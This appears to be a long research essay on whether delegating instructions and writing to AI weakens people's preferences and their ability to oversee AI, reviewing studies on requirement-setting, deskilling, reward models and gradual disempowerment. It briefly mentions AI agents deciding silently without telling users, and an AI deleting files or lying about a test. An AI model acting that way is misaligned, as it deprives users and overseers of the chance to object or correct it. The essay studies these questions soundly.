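An instruction to an AI states a preference. Someone who asks for "a quiet hotel near the station" prefers quiet hotels to noisy ones and nearby hotels to distant ones. She hasn't mentioned price, so the AI has to ask about it or decide for her. Some researchers have tried to find out who decides such details by breaking requests into parts and tracing where each part came from.

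### One request and its requirements

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes a goal as an outcome together with a set of requirements. The outcome is what the work should produce, such as an itinerary for a full day in Manhattan. The requirements are separate yes-or-no conditions, such as "include a rest stop after lunch". Smaller goals, such as a plan for the afternoon, fall between the two.

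If a traveller asks an AI to plan a full day in Manhattan, a rest stop could get into her itinerary in three ways. She might ask for it at the start because she has a bad knee. She might ask for it only after the AI's first draft has her walking across a bridge straight after lunch. Or the AI might say it will include one without her ever mentioning it.

The final itinerary could be identical in all three cases. But in the first she stated a preference she already had, in the second reading the draft made her notice one, and in the third she may have no view about resting.

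### Who set the requirements in 638 conversations

Kim and colleagues built a program called CoTrace to tell such cases apart. It uses LLMs to split each message into single actions, such as asking for something or providing a draft, and to label each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither. The LLMs then list the requirements, record who created or changed each one, and rate how strongly earlier actions influenced it. An indirect influence scores from 1 to 3 and a direct one scores 4 or 5. CoTrace adds up these scores to calculate the user's share and the AI's.

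In the second case above, the traveller's request for a rest stop would score 5, and the AI's draft might score 2. But a draft is normally treated as carrying out the goal, so those 2 points would not count towards the AI's share of goal-shaping, even if the traveller would never have thought of resting without the draft. CoTrace's goal-shaping figures may therefore understate how much the AI influences what people ask for.

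The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations with chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI did 11–26% of the work of shaping goals, depending on the task, and nearly all of the work of carrying them out. It rarely shaped the overall goal, but contributed more to the smaller goals and most to individual requirements. The AI created 33% of the requirements in conversations about academic writing, 38% in those about planning and 47% in those about data analysis. So people can set the overall goal and still leave a third or more of the requirements to the AI.

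That may not matter much in technical work, where the AI often added checks and constraints that users rarely specify. Many people don't care how a program handles a missing value, as long as it works. In writing and planning, the AI mostly added the kinds of requirements that users also set themselves, so users were more likely to have had preferences about them.

The exact percentages depend on which LLM does the scoring. One of the researchers checked more than 160 items at each stage and agreed with at least 92% of them. But when Claude 4.5 Sonnet extracted the requirements instead of GPT-5.2, its results overlapped with GPT-5.2's by only 70% on average, and a small Llama model's overlapped by 28%. The broad pattern is more reliable, because it held when the researchers corrupted up to 30% of the labels. The sample also consisted of sustained collaborations, so it is probably weak evidence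 about people who send a one-line request and accept the result.

### Chatbots and agents

Kim and colleagues also examined conversations with AI agents, which can take actions such as searching or running code without checking with the user each time. Agents created about 5% of the requirements in writing, 6% in data analysis and 18% in planning, a far smaller share than the chatbots did.

CoTrace counts a requirement only if someone states it in the conversation. If an agent picks a cheap hotel without comment, it has made a decision about price that CoTrace doesn't count. The two sets of conversations also came from different people and partly different models. The comparison therefore doesn't show that agents leave more of the decisions to people.

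A simulation avoided that second problem. AI models played both the user and the assistant on the same tasks in two settings. When the assistant had to send a message before each action, it created 42.9% of the requirements, compared with 24.5% when it could act without sending one. Kim and colleagues think the messages gave it a chance to state its plans instead of acting silently. If so, agents may decide as much as chatbots but tell users less about what they decide, which gives users fewer chances to object.

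In another simulation, when the researchers told the simulated user to give only vague hints, the share of requirements that came from the assistant rose from 31% to 70%. One simulated user mentioned that two mathematical problems "might be relevant" to a review of earlier research, and the assistant decided that the review had to be a single narrative without subheadings. The simulation shows how an AI responds to vague instructions, but not how often real people give them. Sessions with more requirements did not produce better work.

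### Ten users look back

Kim and colleagues tested whether people know who decided what. Ten people planned a trip with an AI and rated their own and the AI's contributions on a five-point scale, then rated them again after seeing CoTrace's analysis of their conversation.

Participants' ratings of how much of the work they had carried out themselves fell by 1.8 points on average. Their ratings of how much the AI had shaped the goals moved by an average of 1.6 points, but some rose and others fell, so the overall average dropped by only 0.4 points. The study suggests that participants were unsure how much the AI had decided for them, though Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have moved their ratings towards the numbers on the screen. It doesn't show that people generally underestimate how much an AI decides for them.

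Nine of the ten said the analysis had shown them something they hadn't noticed. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Another objected that the program had missed "the cognitive work of choosing between the items" that the AI suggested. This is a good objection, because someone who picks one of six restaurants may form a preference while doing so, even if the AI wrote the whole list.

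### What instructions leave out

An instruction is underspecified if it leaves open choices that the person would care about. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a developer who tells an AI trip adviser to be friendly and not to make bookings, but doesn't mention visas or the weather. When a customer asks for a week in China in July, the AI may or may not warn her that she needs a visa.

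The researchers collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and describing products. They included a requirement only if at least one of three people considered it important. They then wrote instructions that each stated ten of the 20 requirements, and measured how often three models met the stated and unstated ones.

In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Models were better at guessing requirements about format (70.7%) than ones that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), such as warning about bad weather. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably guess more requirements. But a better model can guess what most people want without knowing what a particular person wants. An AI will probably guess that the resident's comment on the forest plan should be polite and start with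 her main point, but it has no way to guess that she would accept clearing the strip if the footpath stays.

When developers switched to a newer version of a model, performance on requirements they had left it to guess was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% as performance on requirements they had stated. People who get what they want by default may not realise they have a preference until the default changes.

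Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because the models met fewer of the stated requirements as the list grew. Yang and colleagues also think underspecification matters less for ordinary users than for developers, because an ordinary user needs only one satisfactory answer and can keep asking until she gets it. That is true if she can recognise a satisfactory answer.

People may leave details out of their instructions to AI because they don't care about them, expect the AI to guess, can't put what they want into words, or haven't decided. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) discusses what software engineers call tacit knowledge, which people don't mention because they don't realise they have it or struggle to express it. Engineers have long used interviews to draw it out.

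Several studies suggest that much of the difficulty in instructing AI lies in putting preferences into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that as few as two of a person's choices predicted her preferences as well as instructions she had written. They attribute most of this advantage to the difficulty people have in turning their preferences into instructions. People also often misjudged which method worked better for them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who had said what mattered to them in an AI's answers and then rated some answers. The stated priorities revealed little about which concrete features raised the ratings.

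Written instructions can even be misleading. In an experiment reported in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), people described which email addresses a program should accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", but then accepted one ending in ".edu". This person may have forgotten about universities or never had a firm rule.

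So an incomplete instruction is poor evidence that someone lacks a preference. If the resident asks for "a comment against clearing the forest", she may have a clear view on the strip that she didn't mention.

### Changing the standard while judging the results

Sometimes people can't give complete instructions in advance because they work out what they want while looking at the results. This finding about LLMs goes back to *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which called it "criteria drift" and compared it to teachers revising their marking schemes as they read students' work.

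One study looked at nine people who build products with LLMs as they set up automatic checks of an AI's work. The AI had picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. To set up the checks, the participants wrote criteria and graded some of the AI's results as good or bad.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. One noticed that the AI sometimes turned the hashtag "#Nike" into plain "Nike" and had to decide whether that was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

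This fits the idea that people often construct their preferences when they have to choose. It also suggests that reading an AI's draft could help people form a preference. If the resident reads a draft that opposes all clearance and thinks "I wouldn't go that far", she has learned that she would accept some clearance.

But not every change of criteria is a discovery. Two participants first required everything the AI picked out to be a proper noun. After seeing it often fail, they wanted to require this of most items instead. They may have realised the rule was stricter than they needed, or lowered their standards to what the AI could do. One of the two also gave some results bad grades just to be consistent with earlier grades.

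The study was small, participants had at most 40 minutes to try the tool, and few people have strong feelings about names in tweets. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, a 2026 study of people's own conversations with AI, eight people rated the answers they received over two weeks and later reconsidered some of the ratings. Some changed their minds after trying what the AI had suggested, such as a recipe. One used the attractions and hotels from an AI's itinerary but changed the schedule. The resident can revise her comment after reading a draft, but she can't try out clearing the forest the way someone can try a recipe.

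### AI that asks questions

The best argument against the worry is that AI can help people find out what they want. For example, it can ask the resident whether she would accept the strip, a question she might not consider when writing alone.

Li and colleagues introduced this approach for LLMs. They had 388 people tell an AI which articles they would like to read, when they thought it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. Some wrote a short paragraph. Others spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions, which were open-ended, yes-or-no, or about how they would judge a specific case. In the articles task, some people instead labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had told it.

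In most comparisons, answering questions gave GPT-4 more useful information than writing a paragraph. Yes-or-no questions did better than writing in all three areas, though the difference in the one about stealing bread could have been due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

To check whether the questions had changed people's preferences, the researchers also compared how many people answered yes to each new case after talking to GPT-4 with how many did after writing a paragraph. They saw no systematic difference. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because each group had only 20 to 30 people, and the averages could have stayed the same if the AI had pushed some people towards yes and others towards no.

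Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model to ask better questions. They removed some details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With one question for each missing detail, the model recovered 78% of the details, compared with 28% before training.

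They then tested both versions with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph and asked for an image like it. The assistant asked up to 15 questions, stopping whenever the participant chose, and then produced the image. With the trained version, people answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9 and finished about a minute and a half sooner. Their final images were also modestly more like the photographs. The trained version's questions were longer, so answering fewer of them did not mean reading less.

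The photograph stayed on the screen throughout, so participants never had to decide what they wanted. The experiment shows that questions can help people state a preference, but it didn't test whether they help people form one. Participants also left out details they could see, which strengthens the case that people can give incomplete instructions even when they have already formed a preference.

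Neither experiment tested whether people later became better or worse at giving instructions without the AI's questions. Pranav and colleagues' design allows a simple first check, because participants wrote a first request in each of six rounds before answering any of that round's questions. If those requests became more complete over the six rounds, people might be learning which details to mention. If they became shorter, people might be relying on the assistant to ask for details, which could be sensible but could become a problem when they don't have the assistant.

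### AI that shows what could be different

Asking people what they want works less well when they haven't decided. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) gives the example of asking "what kind of tone do you want?" when the user doesn't know. The researchers trained models to offer varied options while a user is unsure and to refine the work once the user's wishes become clearer. In a study with 75 people, this improved satisfaction and efficiency. But the training assumes that users always have a preference to find, because the simulated users had complete sets of wishes from the start and couldn't express them until the model uncovered them.

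DimSteer (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) is a writing tool with sliders that show people some of the ways a text could be different. To make the sliders, the researchers had an LLM write 30 versions of a text and looked for the main ways its internal activity varied between them. Another LLM gave these dimensions names, such as "formality" or "urgency", and each became a slider. Sixteen people revised five short texts with the sliders and five by typing instructions.

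The participants reported less effort with the sliders (a median of 2 out of 7, compared with 6) and spent about 3.2 minutes on each text instead of 5.7. They felt equally successful with both methods. All 16 agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for those changes.

Participants wrote down what they intended to change before seeing the sliders, which helps to interpret these ratings. One wanted a work message to have "more seriousness" and recognised "formality" as "what I meant", a better word for a preference they already had. Another wanted a description of a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, and liked a slider called "dissonance", which they hadn't known how to ask for. A third was "a little confused as to what to ask" and chose "vividness" and "sensory" to try. It is much harder to say whether the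 sliders revealed this third person's preference or created it.

The sliders reflected how the model's texts varied, which may not be what matters most to the writer. If the resident used DimSteer for her comment, it might offer her "formality" and "urgency" but nothing about the footpath. She might adjust the tone until she was satisfied and never notice that the comment asked for the wrong thing. The researchers had also told participants to rely on the sliders, which limited what they could ask for. When asked which method they would use for their own writing, eight participants chose the sliders and eight chose typed instructions. Mallavarapu and Gu did not test whether people could later name such dimensions without the tool.

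### Drawing out a preference or supplying one

An AI draws out a preference if it helps someone express or discover what she would have wanted anyway. It supplies one if she ends up wanting something because the AI happened to offer it. Researchers can't tell the two apart by measuring satisfaction, because people may be equally pleased in both cases. A better match between the person's judgements and the result isn't enough either, if the AI influenced those judgements.

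Researchers could separate them by randomly varying what the AI offers. *Is That Clear?* (2026) used part of this method. Its assistant asked about two of the three choices in each task and filled in the third at random. A follow-up study could check whether people later prefer whatever the AI filled in.

For example, they could describe the forest plan to several hundred people and have them choose between pairs of results, such as clearing the strip but keeping the footpath, or clearing nothing and building 20 fewer homes. These choices would reveal preferences that people might not be able to put into words. Everyone would also read the same facts about the footpath and planting new trees elsewhere, so that all groups knew about the same options.

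The researchers would then randomly assign people to four groups. The first group would write instructions for a comment on their own, and the second would answer an AI's open questions. The AI would suggest a condition to each of the other groups, proposing that the third ask to keep the footpath and the fourth ask for new planting. A week later, everyone would state their conditions without AI and choose between the pairs again.

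If the AI's suggestions mostly draw out preferences, people's conditions should match their original choices, whichever suggestion they saw. If the suggestions supply preferences, more people should insist on the footpath in the third group than in the fourth. For example, if 60% did so in the third group and 35% in the fourth, the choice of suggestion would account for the difference of 25 percentage points.

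The group that wrote alone would show how much preferences change without AI, so the study could correct for that change. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) made a similar correction when people's standards for judging research ideas changed between two rounds. Some participants should also skip the first set of choices, since choosing might itself help people form a preference.

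To test people's later ability, the researchers would have everyone write instructions for a new plan, for a car park or a bus route, without help. They would then compare these instructions with people's choices between concrete results. If people who had answered the AI's questions now left out fewer of the conditions that mattered to them, the questions would have taught them something. If they left out more than the people who had written alone, they might have come to depend on being asked.

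A difference between the footpath and planting groups wouldn't necessarily mean the AI had done harm, because someone who had never thought about the footpath might be glad the AI brought it up. So at the end, the researchers should tell people that the AI's suggestion was chosen at random, show them the suggestion they didn't get, and ask whether they still want the same thing.

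## Whether weaker preferences would make people worse at overseeing AI

There seems to be no experiment on whether people who delegate their writing become worse at overseeing AI. The reason to expect this is an argument with four premises:

1. Overseeing an AI takes someone who knows what they want from it.
2. People come to know what they want, and stay able to say it, by practising putting it into words.
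3. Delegating writing takes away that practice.
4. Nothing else replaces it.

If any of these is false, people could delegate their writing and still oversee AI well.

### What an ignorant client can outsource

The AI researcher John Wentworth argues that people can't reliably outsource thinking they don't understand. He illustrates this with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. Nobody could draw these lines, but the client can't see why. Wentworth is criticising plans to have AI do alignment research, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend. He expects the client's ignorance to be the main limit on what such outsourcing can achieve.

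His main reason is that an ignorant client may not notice a failure. She may accept work that only looks right, or misunderstand the expert without realising it. She then can't find the problem and fix it, because she doesn't know there is one.

Readers of his essay replied that people outsource thinking all the time, because it is often easier to check work than to do it. One said that President Kennedy could have offered a prize for a moon landing without knowing how to build a rocket, since anyone could see whether the astronauts had landed. Louis XV, by contrast, had plenty of money to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but there was no standard way to tell whether a treatment worked.

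Wentworth answered with a story about his uncle, who hired someone to build an app for his septic business and got a slow, buggy one. His uncle could see that it was slow, but he couldn't tell a good developer from a bad one before paying, and he probably didn't realise how much better the app could have been. Wentworth thinks outsourcing mostly works when the product is standardised or when other experts can spot bad work, as doctors can to some extent.

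The readers seem to be right about much of what people ask AI to do. Someone who can't program can still notice that a program crashes. And many of the things an overseer most needs to catch, such as an AI deleting files or lying about a test, go against preferences that are hardly in doubt and that people can recognize without writing about them.

The client's ignorance matters more when success depends on what she wants. Other doctors may catch a doctor's mistake, but the resident's neighbours can't tell that her comment on the forest plan misstates her ranking unless she has told them what it is. She may also have a lot to check. Chatbots created a third or more of the requirements in the planning and academic writing that Kim and colleagues analysed with CoTrace.

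Wentworth still expects a client who understands somewhat more to do somewhat better. If the resident knows only that she opposes clearing the whole forest, she can reject a draft that supports it, but she will miss a mistake about the strip. So the weaker people's preferences are, the worse their oversight would probably be, mainly on questions that are personal or contested.

### Judging what one could not write

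A client may know what she wants without being able to write it down well. People often recognise good work they couldn't have produced.

Michael Samoilov, an essayist who doesn't let AI write any of his original prose, describes his mother, an immigrant who has read a lot of English literature. She can tell when English is well written, but she can't edit her own emails until they are good. Samoilov concludes that people learn to write only by writing. His example also shows that someone can be a good judge of prose without being able to write it well. But she is judging the quality of the English, and to judge whether an email asks for the right thing, she also has to know what she wants to ask for.

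A commenter who disagreed with Samoilov described asking Claude to improve an unclear sentence about waiting for a bus. Claude suggested three versions. None worked, which made the commenter realise that the idea itself was unclear and the sentence needed to be cut. Judging the AI's drafts led the commenter to think harder, but the commenter had written the rest of the passage and knew what it was meant to do.

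A related dispute took place in March 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, Justis Mills warned that readers who recognise AI prose will assume there is probably no good idea behind it. Łukasz Stafiniak's *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (2026), which lists Claude as co-author, describes the problem Mills sees as people giving an LLM a vague idea and getting back polished paragraphs. Stafiniak accepts that this happens but thinks one way of writing with an LLM is worth defending.

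Mills is mainly concerned with readers, but polished paragraphs could mislead the writer too. When the resident writes a clear paragraph herself, its clarity is some evidence that she has made up her mind. She may draw the same conclusion from a clear paragraph an AI wrote, though its clarity is no evidence that she has decided.

Fourie offers a simple model of why judging matters more as drafting gets cheaper:

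versions she can consider = hours available / (hours to write one + hours to check one)

Suppose a scholar has 40 hours, and each version of her argument takes seven hours to write and one to check. She can consider five versions. If an AI cuts the writing to one hour, she can consider 20. But even if writing took no time, she could consider only 40, because she would still have to check each one.

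Fourie also suggests that an AI's first draft can bias the checking:

perceived quality = true quality + α × similarity to the first draft + random error

Here α is the weight the author unintentionally gives to a version's similarity to the first draft. Suppose the resident would, on reflection, give 7 out of 10 to a comment that accepts clearing the strip and 5 to one that opposes all clearance. If the AI's first draft opposed all clearance, similarity might add 3 points to the second comment, so she would rate it 8 and choose it. Asking for 20 more versions might not help her. If α is large enough, more versions can even make her choice worse, because one of them is more likely to resemble the first draft.

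Fourie expects α to be larger when the author is uncertain and when her judgement is weak. The claim about weak judgement is a conjecture, and nobody has tested the model on scholars. If it is right, people with unsettled preferences would be the worst at checking AI drafts, as those worried about oversight would predict.

A trial in medicine offers some evidence that beginners are poor judges of plausible text. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 novice medical students and found that misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Students who saw misleading explanations were also not reliably more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The resident knows more about her own wishes than these students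 knew about disease, but if she has never thought about the strip, she may be a beginner on that question.

To judge a draft, she needs a standard that doesn't come from the draft. Fourie recommends that authors first record their main claim, evidence and doubts in a form they can check later, though it needn't be elegant. For the resident, a few rough lines about the strip and the footpath would do. So to oversee AI, people seem to need practice at deciding and at noting down their decisions, which they could keep up while delegating nearly all of their prose.

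### Skills that fade under automation

People who delegate most of their writing may not keep up even that much practice. The nearest evidence of what would happen to them comes from research on automation. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described operators who monitor an automatic industrial process and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator moves the process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target.

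Bainbridge points out that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now be inexperienced. In a passage quoted on the website Inner Airmanship (2018), she adds that operators usually have to take over when something is wrong, which calls for unusual actions and arguably more skill than normal. Similarly, someone might let an AI write all her routine messages and step in only for a letter to an estranged brother, when it is hardest to say what she wants.

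More recent evidence comes from the study of doctors that Cash and colleagues cite, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had carried out more than 2,000 colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a camera). After the centres introduced the AI tool, it was on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

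Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without it afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6.0 percentage points ran from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

But the centres also got busier in those months. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could explain the drop. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and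 thinks they may just have changed their habits.

The results for colonoscopies with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before the tool was introduced. The difference could be due to chance, but if the tool does help doctors find adenomas, as many randomised trials suggest, the patients or the working conditions may have changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI, because they compared doctors using it with doctors who had got worse at working without it.

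*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this Polish study. A newer trial in Norway did not find any. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a different measure from the Polish one:

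| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases, but this doesn't rule out a loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a drop of about five percentage points. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came on average about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling.

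Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in study design that might explain the conflicting results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Relying on AI may therefore make doctors less attentive for a while without destroying their skill.

If the same is true of preferences, someone who delegates her writing might pay less attention to what she wants while using the AI and recover when she stops. Her abilities would not be permanently weakened, but her oversight could still suffer, because people oversee an AI while they are using it.

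### When an AI's answer replaces "I don't know"

To oversee an AI well, people sometimes have to admit that they haven't decided what they want. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), a study of film trivia, suggests that access to an AI could make people less likely to admit this. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people about visual details, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. All participants could decline to answer, and some could also ask an AI. The researchers had chosen questions that this AI nearly always got wrong.

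In the experiment with the largest gap, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people with AI declined 3%. In another, the figures were 17% and 1%. The effect was much the same whether the AI's answer appeared automatically or only when people asked for it.

In the groups that had no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Gaining or losing ten cents per answer made people ask the AI less often and answer more accurately, but those with AI still rarely declined to answer. In one experiment with these payments, they declined to answer 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without AI.

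Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly relying on a good tool because it was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has found chatbots mostly right about films has a reason to believe this one, and newer models often got all but one of the six questions right. The large drop in accuracy is more worrying because it suggests that some people got questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

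The payments made people more willing to use their own judgement, so the researchers conclude that AI had affected people's willingness to do so and not their capacity. They didn't test anyone after taking the AI away, so the study is not evidence of deskilling.

It also isn't about preferences. An AI might give the right colour for a turtle, but it can't determine whether the resident would accept losing the strip, so she has less reason to defer to it. However, unlike a question about a turtle, which makes people ask themselves whether they know the answer, a finished comment doesn't prompt her to ask herself whether she has decided.

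### What could replace the practice

Even if delegating writing deprives people of practice, they might get it elsewhere or manage without it. A second AI could check the first, and might catch a draft that opposes clearing the strip when the resident accepted it in her notes. But it can't tell her whether to accept the clearing if she hasn't decided. Wentworth makes a similar point about the client in the sketch. If she hires someone to check the lines, she has to judge whether the checking is any good, so she eventually has to learn something about lines.

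An AI could also learn what people want from their choices, as in Ellis and Huang's study. This should work well for things people choose often, such as restaurants or report layouts, but the resident has never chosen between forests. If an AI decides which options she sees, her choices also partly reflect its decisions.

Institutions can test whether people understand what they submit. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, say that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They allow AI but require a video of an author explaining the work. A council could likewise ask residents one or two questions in person, such as whether they would accept clearing the strip. Preparing for such a question would give the resident some of the practice she missed.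 But participants in the choice-blindness experiments fluently defended answers they had never given, so a good explanation wouldn't prove that she had reached the view herself.

The design of the AI matters too. Fourie describes an experiment in which almost a thousand secondary-school students practised maths. While they had AI, students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better than students without AI, and those with a tutor that gave hints but withheld answers did 127% better. After the researchers removed the AI, those who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% below students who had never had AI. The tutor largely prevented this loss. An AI that asks the resident what she would accept before it drafts anything might similarly keep her in practice at forming and stating her preferences.

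Fourie compares delegated writing to the division of labour described by Adam Smith. Smith thought that splitting work into simple tasks made a country richer but dulled the workers' minds, and he wanted education to make up for it. So the claim that nothing can replace the practice that writing gives is probably false, but someone has to provide the replacement and people have to use it. They may not, since students with unrestricted access to AI in the maths experiment overwhelmingly asked for answers rather than explanations.

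### Approval as training data

Weaker preferences could also affect the AI itself, because developers train models partly on what people approve of. In a common method, people see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score. The developers then adjust the AI so that its replies get higher scores. The reward model usually assumes that:

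probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 60% of people choose A over B, the model learns to score A about 0.4 higher. The choices don't include people's reasons.

Suppose reply A says the resident "accepts" clearing the strip, while reply B says she "could probably live with it", which is what she meant. If people choose A because it reads better, their choices train the reward model to score replies like A higher. Random mistakes by different people tend to cancel out, but a shared taste for confident prose pushes the ratings in the same direction. The AI would then write more confidently for everyone, including people who had never rated a reply.

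Wentworth raises the same problem for technical work, where people who can't recognise expert thinking can't reliably reward it. There is some evidence that the same problem could arise with preferences. Most writers in Röttger and colleagues' study preferred paragraphs that made them seem more extreme, and the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study gave more thumbs up when they handed over more of their judgement. But in Sharma and colleagues' study, picking replies by a preference model's scores changed little. It is plausible that mistaken approval makes models worse, but this hasn't been shown.

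Developers can also train models in ways that depend less on people's approval, for example by checking whether code passes its tests. Even people with firm preferences can approve a text that misstates them, so the problem can arise without any loss of ability. Weaker preferences would make this problem worse if they left people with little besides style to judge by. Asking raters what they want before they see any replies would help only if they have already decided.

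### Gradual disempowerment

A larger worry is that many small acts of delegation could together leave people with little control over society. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any AI seizing power. In their view, economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. People also influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. If AI does most of the work, institutions will need people less, and people may find it harder to use the influence they have left.

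Delegated writing could further weaken people's influence. Public comments let residents influence a council only if they convey what residents want. If AI makes the comments more alike and more confident than the people who send them, the council learns less from reading them. But the main argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't depend on this effect. A resident could know exactly what she wants, say it clearly, and still have no influence because the town no longer needs her work or her taxes.

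Critics doubt that people would lose control this way if they had AI systems that reliably served them. Such an AI could warn the resident that the council was ignoring people like her and advise her on how to vote. Kulveit and colleagues don't think this would be enough, because competition could still push companies and governments to rely less on people even if each AI did what its user wanted.

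The critics' answer also assumes that people can tell their AI what they want, or that the AI can find out. An AI adviser can't protect the resident's interest in the forest without knowing whether she would accept losing the strip. If she no longer knows that herself, it can still warn her about threats that nearly everyone would object to, such as losing her vote, but it would have to help her decide about the forest before it could protect her interest there.
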